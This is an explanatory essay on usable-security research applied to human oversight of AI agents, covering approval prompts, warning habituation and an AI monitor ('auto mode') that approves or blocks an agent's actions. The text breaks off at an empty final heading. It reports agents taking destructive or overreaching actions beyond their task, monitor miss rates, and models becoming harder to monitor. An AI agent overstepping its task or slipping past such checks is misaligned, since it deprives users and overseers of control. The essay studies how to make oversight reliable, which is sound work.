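# Usable security and the "weakest link" in human oversight of AI

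## The "weakest link" claim and the 1999 studies that challenged it

Usable security is the study and design of security tools that ordinary people can use correctly while doing something else. The field took shape in the late 1990s, when researchers began to watch people struggle with passwords and encryption software. They found that many failures security staff blamed on carelessness came from tools that were too demanding. Those findings are relevant to human oversight of AI, in which people check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does.

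Some of that oversight happens through approval prompts, which are requests for a person to allow or deny an action before an AI agent carries it out. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or spending money. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free up space on a company server. The agent proposes a long command, which appears on the screen above two buttons. The programmer has approved thirty harmless commands since lunch and approves this one too. It deletes the only copy of the customer records. The company can blame the programmer and discipline or retrain them, or it can blame the prompt and change what the screen shows and what the agent has the power to delete.

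### Two readings of the claim

Security engineers have argued over the same choice for more than 25 years, usually in terms of the "weakest link". The argument is that attackers choose where to attack, so a system is only as secure as its weakest part. People are the part most likely to fail, so they determine how secure the system is. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in 2000 that "people are the weakest link in the chain". *Transforming the "Weakest Link"* (Sasse, Brostoff and Weirich, 2001) quotes this line to dispute it. The paper also cites the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who told a US Senate committee that he had obtained more passwords by tricking users than by cracking.

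The claim that people are the "weakest link" can mean that they play a part in a large share of security failures. It can also mean that they are at fault, and that the remedy is to train, warn or punish them. The first reading can be true even if the second is false. If nine in ten drivers miss the same turning, the road sign is probably at fault. Sasse and colleagues accepted that user behaviour enables many breaches, and agreed that more technology alone would not help. They objected to the label because it implies blame, and compared it to the "human error" mindset that, in their view, held back the design of safety-critical systems until the late 1980s.

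The engineering principle behind the "weakest link" slogan applies to any component of a system, not just people. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) list a "weakest link property" among the things that make security hard to design for, meaning that a networked computer is only as secure as its weakest component. They conclude that, because one error can be enough for an attacker, designers must make software that guides users through every part of their security instead of leaving them to explore it as they would a word processor.

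### Twelve people and an encryption program

Whitten and Tygar wanted to know whether good interface design by ordinary standards is good enough for security. They chose PGP 5.0, a program for encrypting and signing email, because it had an attractive interface and its makers advertised it as accessible to novices. First they defined what they were testing for. Security software is usable, on their definition, if the people expected to use it:

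1. reliably learn which security tasks they need to perform;
2. can work out how to perform them;
3. don't make dangerous errors; and
4. are comfortable enough with the interface to go on using it.

"They should have read the manual" is no defence under this definition. What counts is what the expected users actually do.

Besides the weakest link property, Whitten and Tygar named four others that set security apart from most software. Users are unmotivated, since they sit down to send email and either put off learning about security or assume that it is working. Security policies are abstract rules, which come naturally to programmers but to few other people. Feedback is hard to provide because a security configuration is complex and only the user knows what they want from it. The last is the "barn door property", named after the proverb about locking the barn once the horse has gone. If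 a secret is left unprotected even briefly, nobody can be sure that an attacker has not read it. An agent's approval prompt shares at least two of these properties. The user is unmotivated, as the programmer was when they wanted disk space, and the harm may be permanent, as it was for the deleted customer records.

For the test, Whitten and Tygar recruited twelve experienced email users aged 20 to 49. All had attended at least some college, and none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send the candidate's secret proposed itinerary to five team members in signed and encrypted email. A test monitor replied as the team members, for example to complain that a message would not decrypt. Whitten and Tygar pointed out that the help in these replies might hide a usability problem but would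 not create one.

Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Three sent the secret without encrypting it. Two of them noticed the mistake immediately, while the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted the message without showing it. Seven encrypted the message with only their own public keys, and just two of those seven corrected the mistake before time ran out, after fairly explicit hints.

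PGP gives each person a pair of keys. The public key works like an open padlock that its owner hands out to anyone who wants a copy, and only the owner's private key can open it once it is locked. To send the campaign manager a secret message, a participant had to lock it with the manager's public key. The seven who made that last error used their own public keys instead, so the team members received messages that only the sender could open. The mistake is easy to make because an ordinary key both locks and unlocks a door, and PGP's buttons showed ordinary-looking keys and locks. Whitten and Tygar had marked those images as likely to mislead in their own inspection of the interface.

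Twelve people are too few to estimate how often the public would fail, but carelessness is a poor explanation when seven educated adults separately make the same mistake. People also made this mistake with a more modern PGP tool. In *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) gave the tool to ten pairs of students. Only one pair managed to exchange encrypted email, and in seven pairs, including the successful one, someone encrypted a message with their own key.

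Whitten and Tygar's more ambitious thesis, that security needs its own usability standard, has won less support from their allies. Sasse and colleagues replied that Whitten and Tygar had found PGP's faults with standard methods, and that existing design knowledge, properly applied, would help a great deal.

### Passwords and the circle of distrust

Office workers could not give up passwords the way a frustrated PGP user could give up encryption and send plain email. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied how these workers coped. The researchers collected 139 questionnaires, about half from a technology company and the rest from organisations around the world, then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm.

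Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form. The other half left the question blank, so the true share could be anywhere from half to nearly everyone. People said they did it because they had many passwords and had to change them regularly; one employee wrote his down because he had to change it every month. Others numbered their passwords (name1, name2, name3), which the system accepted, but similar items interfere with each other in memory, so they had trouble recalling them and wrote those down too. Regular changes were meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but they led people to choose passwords that were easier to guess and to leave them on paper where others could find them.

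Employees also knew very little about the threat. Both firms had staff invent their own passwords but seldom told them what makes a password strong. Security departments followed a military "need-to-know" doctrine, which holds that the less people know about a mechanism, the harder it is to attack. One employee reasoned that a stranger was unlikely to guess something like a wife's maiden name, but names are among the first passwords that cracking programs guess. Employees were more motivated than the departments supposed. At the construction firm, where threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords.

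Adams and Sasse described a vicious circle. Employees who cannot work with a rule find a way round it. The security department sees the evasion, concludes that users are "inherently insecure", and brings in stricter rules. The stricter rules take more effort to follow, so employees evade them more and come to respect the other rules less as well.

Sasse and colleagues later checked one of these departmental beliefs against records at BT, the British telephone company. Security staff there blamed the rising number of password resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", meaning employees who asked for six or more a month. Six months of helpdesk logs showed that 91.7% of resets came from everyone else. (Sasse and colleagues go on to infer that more than 90% of users can't cope with passwords. That doesn't follow, since the figure counts resets and not people, but it does dispose of the repeat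 offenders.)

Adams and Sasse's 1999 study has an obvious weakness, because people explaining why they broke a rule have a motive to blame the rule. Later evidence on forced password changes does not depend on such explanations. Ross Anderson (2020) recounts in *Psychology and Usability*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that the US standards agency NIST recommended regular changes in 2003 and the big auditing firms pressed the advice on their clients. Researchers then examined a system that enforced such changes and found that they could guess over 40% of passwords from the previous ones. NIST reversed its advice in 2017.

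### Kinds of error, and who pays for them

Drawing on safety research, Anderson sorts human errors by the kind of thinking involved. Slips and lapses occur in routine, practised action. A driver who means to stop at the supermarket takes the usual road home instead, and people who have learned to click "OK" on pop-up boxes to get their work done will click it on a dangerous one. In rule-based mistakes, people follow the strongest rule they know when a different one applies, for instance by trusting a web address because it begins with the name of their bank. Misconceptions arise when people don't understand the problem, and Anderson's example is PGP.

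Each needs a different fix, and telling people to be careful is seldom the best one. People leave their cards behind more often when a cash machine dispenses the money before returning the card, so the manufacturer can prevent many of these lapses by reversing the order. To guard against slips, Anderson advises designers to make a dangerous action require a sequence of steps very different from the routine ones. On the programmer's screen, that means deleting a database should not take the same click as listing a folder.

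Anderson argues that organisations often skip repairs like these because the people who could make them often don't bear the loss. In *Economics*, a later chapter of the same book, he writes that trouble follows when the people who guard a system are not the people who suffer when it fails, and that designers often build security mechanisms on purpose to shift liability. He had long made this complaint about banks. In an earlier paper on computer security and liability, he wrote that they use such mechanisms to pass liability to their customers. In one of his examples, UK banks found that 20% of customers never shield the keypad when typing their PINs. The banks used this figure to blame customers whose PINs had been captured by an overhead camera, when they could have designed a better keypad.

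The banks are partly right. Customers who bear no losses might stop taking care, and anyone can cover a keypad with a hand, though Anderson notes that many people feel awkward doing so with a friend beside them. But only the bank can change the keypad, and it has little reason to pay for a new one while customers bear the losses.

### Breach counts and the training remedy

The weakest-link claim holds up reasonably well as a description. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), people contributed to 62% of the breaches in the latest edition of the yearly analysis published by the telecoms company Verizon.

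The figure is much weaker support for the diagnosis because of what it counts. DomainTools (2025), a security company, reproduces the breakdown from the previous edition: abuse of credentials such as passwords appeared in 32% of breaches, "social actions" such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14% and interaction with malware in 7%, with some overlap. Credential abuse, the largest item, means that an attacker logged in as somebody else. Anderson writes that the main cause of attempted password abuse is a break-in at one firm, which exposes millions of passwords for criminals to try elsewhere. Both the person who reused a password and the firm that lost it contributed to that abuse. Attackers also don't always get in through people. In its 2026 release, Verizon (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*) reported that 31% of breaches began with a software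 flaw, the first time in the series' 19 years that flaws ranked ahead of stolen credentials.

Some critics want to drop the metaphor. Verena Zimmermann and Karen Renaud argued in 2019 that organisations treat people as a problem to contain and should see them as part of the solution, since well-meaning employees can contribute to security as well as undermine it. That is more a change of outlook than a finding. However, the "weakest link" diagnosis implies that training people should help a lot, because it places the fault in them.

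*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and, over eight months, sent staff ten different simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages that try to lure the reader into clicking a harmful link. Employees who clicked saw only an error page if they were in the control group, and training material if they were in one of the other four. The training was either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email they had clicked on.

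Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%, and there was no detectable relationship between failure rates and how recently employees had completed the mandatory annual security course. The choice of email mattered far more. The least effective lures drew clicks from 1–2% of recipients, and the most effective from over 30%. Over 56% of employees clicked on at least one link during the study, so the failures were not confined to a small, careless group.

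Ho and colleagues also show why so little teaching took place. Only people who clicked on a lure saw the material, a median of 10% per round, and over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished interactive sessions were 19% less likely to click on a later lure, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The study is therefore strong evidence against phishing training as organisations commonly run it, at least in a hospital system, and weaker evidence against teaching people in general.

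Instruction can work when it gives people something they can do. Anderson and his colleagues divided about 300 science students into three groups. One group got the usual password advice, and another learned to build a password from the initials of a phrase. Cracking software broke about 30% of the first group's passwords and about 10% of the second's, with no significant difference in how often the two groups needed a reset. Some of Anderson's colleagues also trained staff at an English health authority to recognise callers who were fishing for patient records, and the staff detected about 30 such calls a week. The staff also followed a strict rule of discussing records only after ringing back on a number from the health service's internal phone book, so they didn't have to judge whether a caller sounded honest.

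### Blame-free design and the approved command

In human oversight of AI, blame-free design means that when a person approves a harmful action, investigators consider whether the design was at fault before they consider misconduct. Most of the questions they ask come from Whitten and Tygar's definition. Was the programmer made aware that this command, unlike the thirty before it, required a decision about irreplaceable data? Could a competent programmer have worked out from the displayed text, in the time available, what the command would delete? Was one routine click enough to cause an irreversible loss? The type of error also matters. If the programmer clicked out of habit, they would not have read a clearer explanation, and a separate step for deletions would have helped more.

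A company can also test the answer by showing the same prompt, among the same run of harmless ones, to a dozen programmers who don't know what happened. If most of them approve the command, replacing the original programmer will not prevent the next loss. If eleven of the twelve refuse it, the prompt was probably adequate and the original programmer made a mistake.

Without an inquiry of this kind, the blame tends to fall on whoever clicked. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers. Approval prompts easily put people in this position, because each approval leaves a record that a named person said yes. Much as Anderson argued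 about the banks, a vendor that can answer every complaint with that record has less reason to improve the prompt.

Users are still accountable for what they do. Sasse and colleagues objected to blaming users, but they recommended that organisations punish behaviour rather than its consequences. After a break-in, the organisation would investigate how the employee had been acting and penalise serious rule-breaking whether or not it caused the damage, provided that the rules were workable. By that standard, a programmer who switched off a workable approval step against company policy did wrong even if nothing broke, while a programmer who caused damage by approving an unreadable command was unlucky, but no more at fault than colleagues who had approved such commands all week.

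## Why people click through security warnings

The programmer who let an agent delete the customer records could have clicked for several reasons. They may not have looked at the thirty-first command. They may have read it without understanding it, or understood it and decided that checking would take too long. They may have wanted to check whether another copy existed but had no way to find out. The log shows the same click in every case, but a fix for one cause can be useless against the others.

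### Four questions about one click

Lorrie Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, gave designers a checklist for telling such causes apart. She treats a warning as a message that has to get through several stages before it changes what anyone does, and looks for the stage where it failed. Her full list is long, but for a prompt on a screen it comes down to four questions:

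1. Did the person notice the message? If the programmer had stopped looking, they need fewer prompts, or a dangerous one that looks different.
2. Did they understand it and know what to do? If not, the prompt should state the consequence in plain words.
3. Did they think it worth acting on? If past prompts were all false alarms, the designer has to cut the false alarms or the effort of checking.
4. Could they act? A programmer who can't see what a folder holds needs a preview of the files, however careful they are.

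In the 1999 studies, the PGP users who encrypted messages with their own keys failed at the second question, and the office workers who couldn't remember their passwords failed at the fourth. Cranor added the fourth question to an older model of how people process warnings because she had seen people blamed for failing at tasks they weren't capable of doing.

The checklist belongs to a four-step process. The designer first lists every point at which security relies on a person, then asks whether software could do all or part of the job instead. For the tasks that remain, the designer works out how people are likely to fail and then redesigns the task to prevent it. Early anti-virus programs, for example, asked users what to do about every virus they found, while later ones quarantined the file automatically. Cranor's test for keeping a question is whether the user knows something relevant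 that the developer doesn't. In the programmer's case, software can check whether a backup exists, but a person may have to say whether the company still needs the records.

The process also repeats, so a designer who rejected an imperfect automatic tool in the first round may reconsider it after finding that people do the job even worse. The stages affect one another; for example, a run of false alarms can weaken both a person's attention and their willingness to act. Cranor offered all this as a checklist and said its usefulness still needed validation.

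### When the warning stops registering

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal. It happens without any decision to ignore the signal, so people can't reliably report it, and early studies mostly inferred it from behaviour. Bonnie Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues looked for it with brain scans in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition.

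That result was short-term, and people's attention might recover between one day's warnings and the next. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each participant saw 40 different warnings four times a day, mixed in with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest were "polymorphic", meaning their appearance changed, for instance by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. It declined more slowly for the polymorphic warnings.

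Rating warnings inside a scanner is very different from using a computer, so the same researchers ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. They built an app store, told 102 students that it belonged to someone else, and asked them to install and rank three apps each weekday. They told the students not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule first, and they saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Those who saw a changing design also refused 87% at the start, but still refused 76% after three weeks.

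The quiz largely rules out misunderstanding as the cause, but students who broke the rule suffered no visible harm and may have since concluded that the risk was small. The changing design helped, which suggests that lost attention explains a good part of the decline. But adherence fell in that group too, and a red background doesn't help people understand what a permission does.

People also seem to carry the habit from one kind of message to another. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a field experiment that varied the wording and buttons of a consent dialog shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite requests and buttons that stressed the choice was voluntary made people less likely to agree. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence screens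 had taught people to accept anything that looked like one. Similarly, some of the hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* had met so many irrelevant alerts that they came to distrust alerts in general.

A company that shows too many prompts may leave people with less attention for another company's warnings. Better-looking warnings can't fully solve this, because each designer has a reason to make their own the most striking.

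### When the warning isn't worth the time

A person can also read a warning, understand it and reasonably decide to ignore it. Cormac Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that this is what most users do with most security advice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Following advice takes effort, and everyone who follows it pays that cost, usually every day.
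2. Only people who would otherwise have become victims benefit. If an attack hits a fraction *p* of users each year and costs each victim *H*, advice that lowers the fraction by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *H* per user. It can't be worth more than *p* × *H*, which is the entire harm.
3. For most attacks *p* is small or unknown, and the advice prevents only some of them.
4. Banks usually refund stolen money, so users bear only part of *H*.
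5. Users therefore lose by following any advice whose effort costs more than this small expected benefit.

Herley's main example is the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He valued the time of 180 million American adults online at twice the minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. If each spent one minute a day checking web addresses, the cost would be $15.9 billion a year. He put direct losses from phishing in the US at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. Even if the advice prevented every loss, it would cost about 265 times what it saved. If losses were ten times his estimate, the advice would still cost more than it saved.

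Herley got a similar answer by counting only time. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and he assumed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up. That averages 2.2 minutes per user per year, against 365 minutes spent reading addresses. He wanted security staff to stop treating users' time as free, but he didn't conclude that people should ignore all advice.

One objection is that carelessness harms other people. Herley's $60 million total partly covers this because it includes banks' losses as well as customers'. It leaves out cases such as an employee whose click lets criminals into the employer's network. In such cases, *H* should include the employer's loss, and a minute of checking may well be worth it. But if the employer has allowed no time for the check, the employee can still be acting sensibly by skipping it, and the remedy is for the employer to pay for that time.

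Herley's argument is harder to apply to rare but enormous losses. He replies that security experts quote the worst case while users experience the average, and that the worst case is 1/*p* times as large, where *p* is the chance of becoming a victim. For phishing, that factor is about 270. This correction works when *p* is known and the victim can recover. But a firm that has never lost its customer database has no record from which to estimate *p*, and a firm that does lose it may go bankrupt, so an average over many years is of little use to it.

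Herley measured phishing losses among users who were already taking some care. His figure puts an upper limit on what extra care could save, but it is little help in estimating how much phishing would cost if everyone stopped being careful.

### What it costs to read every prompt

The same arithmetic applies to a person who approves actions. In an invented example, a reviewer gets 100 prompts a day and reads each for 20 seconds, which takes about 33 minutes. If one prompt in 2,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees one every 20 working days on average, after about 11.1 hours of reading. At $60 an hour, that reading costs about $667 per harmful action.

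Whether this is money well spent depends on the size of the harm and on the chance that the reviewer spots it. Multiplying the two gives the average loss that reading prevents per harmful action:

| Harm if approved | Reviewer spots 10% | Reviewer spots 50% | Reviewer spots 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $100 | $180 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $2,500 | $4,500 |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |

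Reading pays only where the figure exceeds $667. For a $200 mistake it never does, even if the reviewer is nearly perfect. For a $5,000 mistake it depends on the reviewer's skill, and for a million-dollar one even a poor reviewer is worth paying. (The sums assume that a reviewer who doesn't read approves everything, and they ignore the cost of refusing harmless actions.)

Habituation also lowers the reviewer's chance of spotting harm as prompts pile up, so a company could start in the middle column and end up in the left one without noticing. Suppose software could safely approve 90 of the 100 daily prompts and still pass every harmful one to the reviewer. One in 200 of the prompts the reviewer read would then be harmful, and the cost of reading would fall to $67 for each harmful action. A reviewer who spotted half the harmful actions would now be worth paying even for the $200 mistakes.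 This is why Cranor's process puts automation before redesigning warnings, although the saving disappears if the software approves the harmful actions itself.

### Tired reviewers and trusting ones

A reviewer may know that checking is worthwhile and still stop doing it. One reason is security fatigue, a weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. Brian Stanton and colleagues at NIST interviewed 40 people about their lives online, and more than half brought up fatigue without being asked about it. According to NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016), worn-out people put off decisions, took the easiest option or broke rules. Some doubted that they could protect their data when large organisations failed to protect theirs. Because the interviews relied on people's own descriptions of their weariness, they can't show how much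 of their risky behaviour it causes.

The researchers recommended giving users fewer security decisions, making the right action simple and keeping decisions consistent. Consistency seems to conflict with warnings that keep changing in appearance. A designer can probably do both by varying the part of the warning that attracts attention while keeping the buttons and the rule for using them the same.

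Automation complacency occurs when people check an automated system less because it has usually been right. It can affect reviewers who are well rested and in a good mood. In a typical experiment, volunteers steer a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines, and they are supposed to step in when the system misses a fault. They overlook more of these faults when the system has been consistently reliable. They do much better when watching the engines is their only task.

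In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. That makes sense, because people who practice with a reliable system mostly learn that it is reliable. Experiencing failures works better. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, people who had seen the automation fail during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards than people who had only heard that it could fail, though even they didn't check everything.

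A holiday or a shorter queue should therefore help a tired reviewer more than a trusting one. A company could help the trusting reviewer by planting occasional harmless test failures among the prompts, or by making reviewing a separate job instead of an interruption to other work. But checking less is sometimes sensible. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who study how people supervise machines, have argued that nobody should call an operator complacent before working out how often a good operator would check. In the invented example, a reviewer who skims the $200 prompts and studies the million-dollar ones is using time well.

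### Browser warnings that people heeded

By 2013 many security experts believed that users ignore nearly all warnings. The belief came largely from laboratory studies, in which participants often clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, instead counted what people did in ordinary browsing. They used data from people who had agreed to share usage statistics with the makers of Firefox and Chrome, and covered more than 25 million warnings in May and June of that year. This is the share of warnings that users clicked through:

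| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be an imitation) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while SSL warnings often appeared because a harmless site had let its certificate, the file that proves its identity, expire. Herley had found no evidence that an SSL warning had ever protected a user. The pattern fits his view that people learn which warnings deserve attention, but false alarms can't explain why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users.

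Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations for that 37-point gap. Firefox required three clicks to proceed and Chrome one, but the extra clicks probably mattered little, since Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's and people still bypassed it more often. Firefox's SSL warning looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its count left out the warnings people were most likely to obey. They estimated that this could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

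By default, Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person would see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%. Their behaviour is the same, but in Chrome they see more warnings and have more chance to get used to them. Consistent with this, Chrome users clicked through the most common type of SSL error more often and faster than the rarer types.

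Technical knowledge didn't seem to protect people. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, while Windows users clicked through 8.9%. Linux offers no special defence against phishing that would explain the difference. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of SSL warnings, so few users will see a decisive fact if the designer puts it behind a link.

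These figures describe browsers of more than a decade ago, and Google has changed Chrome a great deal since. Its engineers first tried copying Firefox's warning into Chrome, which lowered the click-through rate but closed only part of the gap. In 2014 they released a new design that made the safe choice a prominent button and the option to proceed less noticeable. The share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. The engineers had mainly hoped to make people understand the threat, and by their own account they failed at that. The design still got millions more people to turn back, but steering people visually works only when the designer already knows which choice is safe.

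Other changes removed the need for a decision. Chrome began to remember exceptions for a limited time. If a certificate appears invalid only because the computer's clock is wrong, Chrome now tells the user to correct the clock. Free services such as Let's Encrypt issue certificates that websites can renew automatically, so fewer harmless sites set off a warning. In 2023 Google also dropped the padlock from Chrome's address bar, because many users thought it meant a site was trustworthy, and by then most phishing sites had one.

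## Where the comparison with AI oversight holds and where it fails

Chrome's engineers got millions more people to turn back from unsafe sites by redesigning a warning. Anyone who expects the same from better approval prompts is relying on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People who oversee AI work under the same conditions as users of security tools.
2. Under those conditions, failures come mainly from design.
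3. The remedies that worked in security are available for AI oversight.
4. Better design can therefore make human oversight of AI reliable.

The conclusion is too strong even if every premise is true. After Chrome's redesign, 38% of people still clicked through the warning. That was a big improvement for a browser, but no company would call a reviewer reliable if they let through 38% of dangerous commands. The premises also have problems.

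### Busy users and dedicated reviewers

Users of security tools make security checks while trying to do something else, seldom encounter real harm, and rarely find out whether they decided well. The programmer who approved the deletion was in the same position. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users of agents must pursue their own goal while judging each step as an expert would. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan says.

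The comparison is much weaker for people whose whole job is to review. A bank might pay an analyst to examine the payments an AI agent proposes, train them, and plant test cases to show them how many they miss. Checking is then the analyst's main task and feedback is good, though real harm is still rare. Whitten and Tygar themselves contrasted ordinary users of security software with operators of safety-critical systems.

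Dedicated reviewers fail too, since automation complacency affects experts as well as novices. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with time, because people who stop doing a job themselves lose the skill to judge it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same "irony of automation", in which machines take over the routine work and leave people to handle rare emergencies without the practice they need. The evidence that this happens with AI agents is still limited, and much of it consists of developers' own accounts and studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

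The first premise therefore holds for most people who use agents, but not for some of those who review them professionally. An employer can make reviewing agents part of a user's job, but it has to pay for the time this takes.

### Mistakes that a better display can't reveal

The claim that failures come from design fits PGP well, because there was a right action and a colleague could have taught it to a user in a few minutes. A better screen should also help with AI oversight if the reviewer struggles because the evidence is hard to find.

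*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of a web-browsing agent. Each had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

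In the second study, people who had accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made, with a link to the evidence for each item. Participants judged some answers with this display and some with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong.

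People caught errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both extra correct judgements came from people no longer rejecting right answers. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but their average confidence in these mistakes was higher with the new one, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale.

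Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and the statistical evidence for the rise in confidence is weak. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. Still, the study is a reason not to judge a display by how quickly people finish or how sure they feel.

Participants could at least have checked the aquarium's prices, but even a competent person may be unable to judge advanced work correctly from what is shown in the time available. Suppose an agent proposes a new method for encrypting hospital records. The hospital's IT manager could study a clear description for a month and still not know whether the method is safe. Reading how the agent reached its answer may not help either, since the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models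 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Defenders of the premise can reply that designers control more than the screen. They can make the agent work in smaller steps, or have it supply a proof that software can check, so that the reviewer only has to decide whether it proves the right thing. This reply is good where people can say in advance what counts as correct. It helps much less with judging whether a research plan is wise, where the only design error may be asking that reviewer to judge it at all.

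### Taking the decision away

Security's strongest remedy was to stop asking users to do the task and automate it completely, which is what Cranor advises trying first. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016. Users can't choose the wrong key because they don't choose keys at all, and more than a billion people now encrypt their messages correctly, which eight of the twelve participants in Whitten and Tygar's study could not do.

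Automatic encryption worked because encrypting a message for its recipient is almost always the right thing to do. An agent's next command may be wrong, and a person checks it because nobody fully trusts the agent. If a second machine would catch more bad commands than the person does, keeping the person in that role doesn't make anyone safer, even though letting a machine approve the commands seems to defeat the purpose of the check.

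Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It also missed nine of 52 real cases of overreach (17%), meaning actions that go beyond the task the agent was given. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic gave no miss rate for people reviewing the same actions, and the sample couldn't have supplied a fair one, because some actions were included only because an employee had refused them.

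A direct comparison followed in August, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's totals:

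| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both auto mode and the testers, the testers would have stopped six commands that auto mode let through, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't protecting their own code, so the study shares a weakness with the laboratory studies that made browser warnings look useless. People may read more carefully when their employer's customer records are at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. The decline within sessions is harder to explain away, because the setting stayed the same while the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

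"Clearly dangerous" commands are also easier for a machine to catch. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on requests that varied in how specific and risky they were. Auto mode let through 70% of the harmful actions that reached its check. This is a second-hand account of an earlier version, and another Claude model did much of the labelling. But the result suggests auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what they want.

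In May 2026, Wang, Li and Tian argued in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people must stay in these decisions. Part of their evidence was that none of the 21 agent products they examined relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Practice has since moved the other way. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

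Their other argument has held up better. Whether an action is acceptable depends partly on facts that are missing from the request, and no model can supply them, however capable it is. A user who says "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies of the code on their own machine, or also the ones their colleagues share. Anthropic's usage data fit this view. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a safe plan because they want something else, and the model can't be sure what they want.

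So the remedy is available for part of the job. On this evidence, a model is already better than a distracted person at spotting plainly destructive commands, but people are still needed to say what they meant. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though the testers' results give little reason to expect an ordinary click-through to amount to a review.

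### Who writes the explanation

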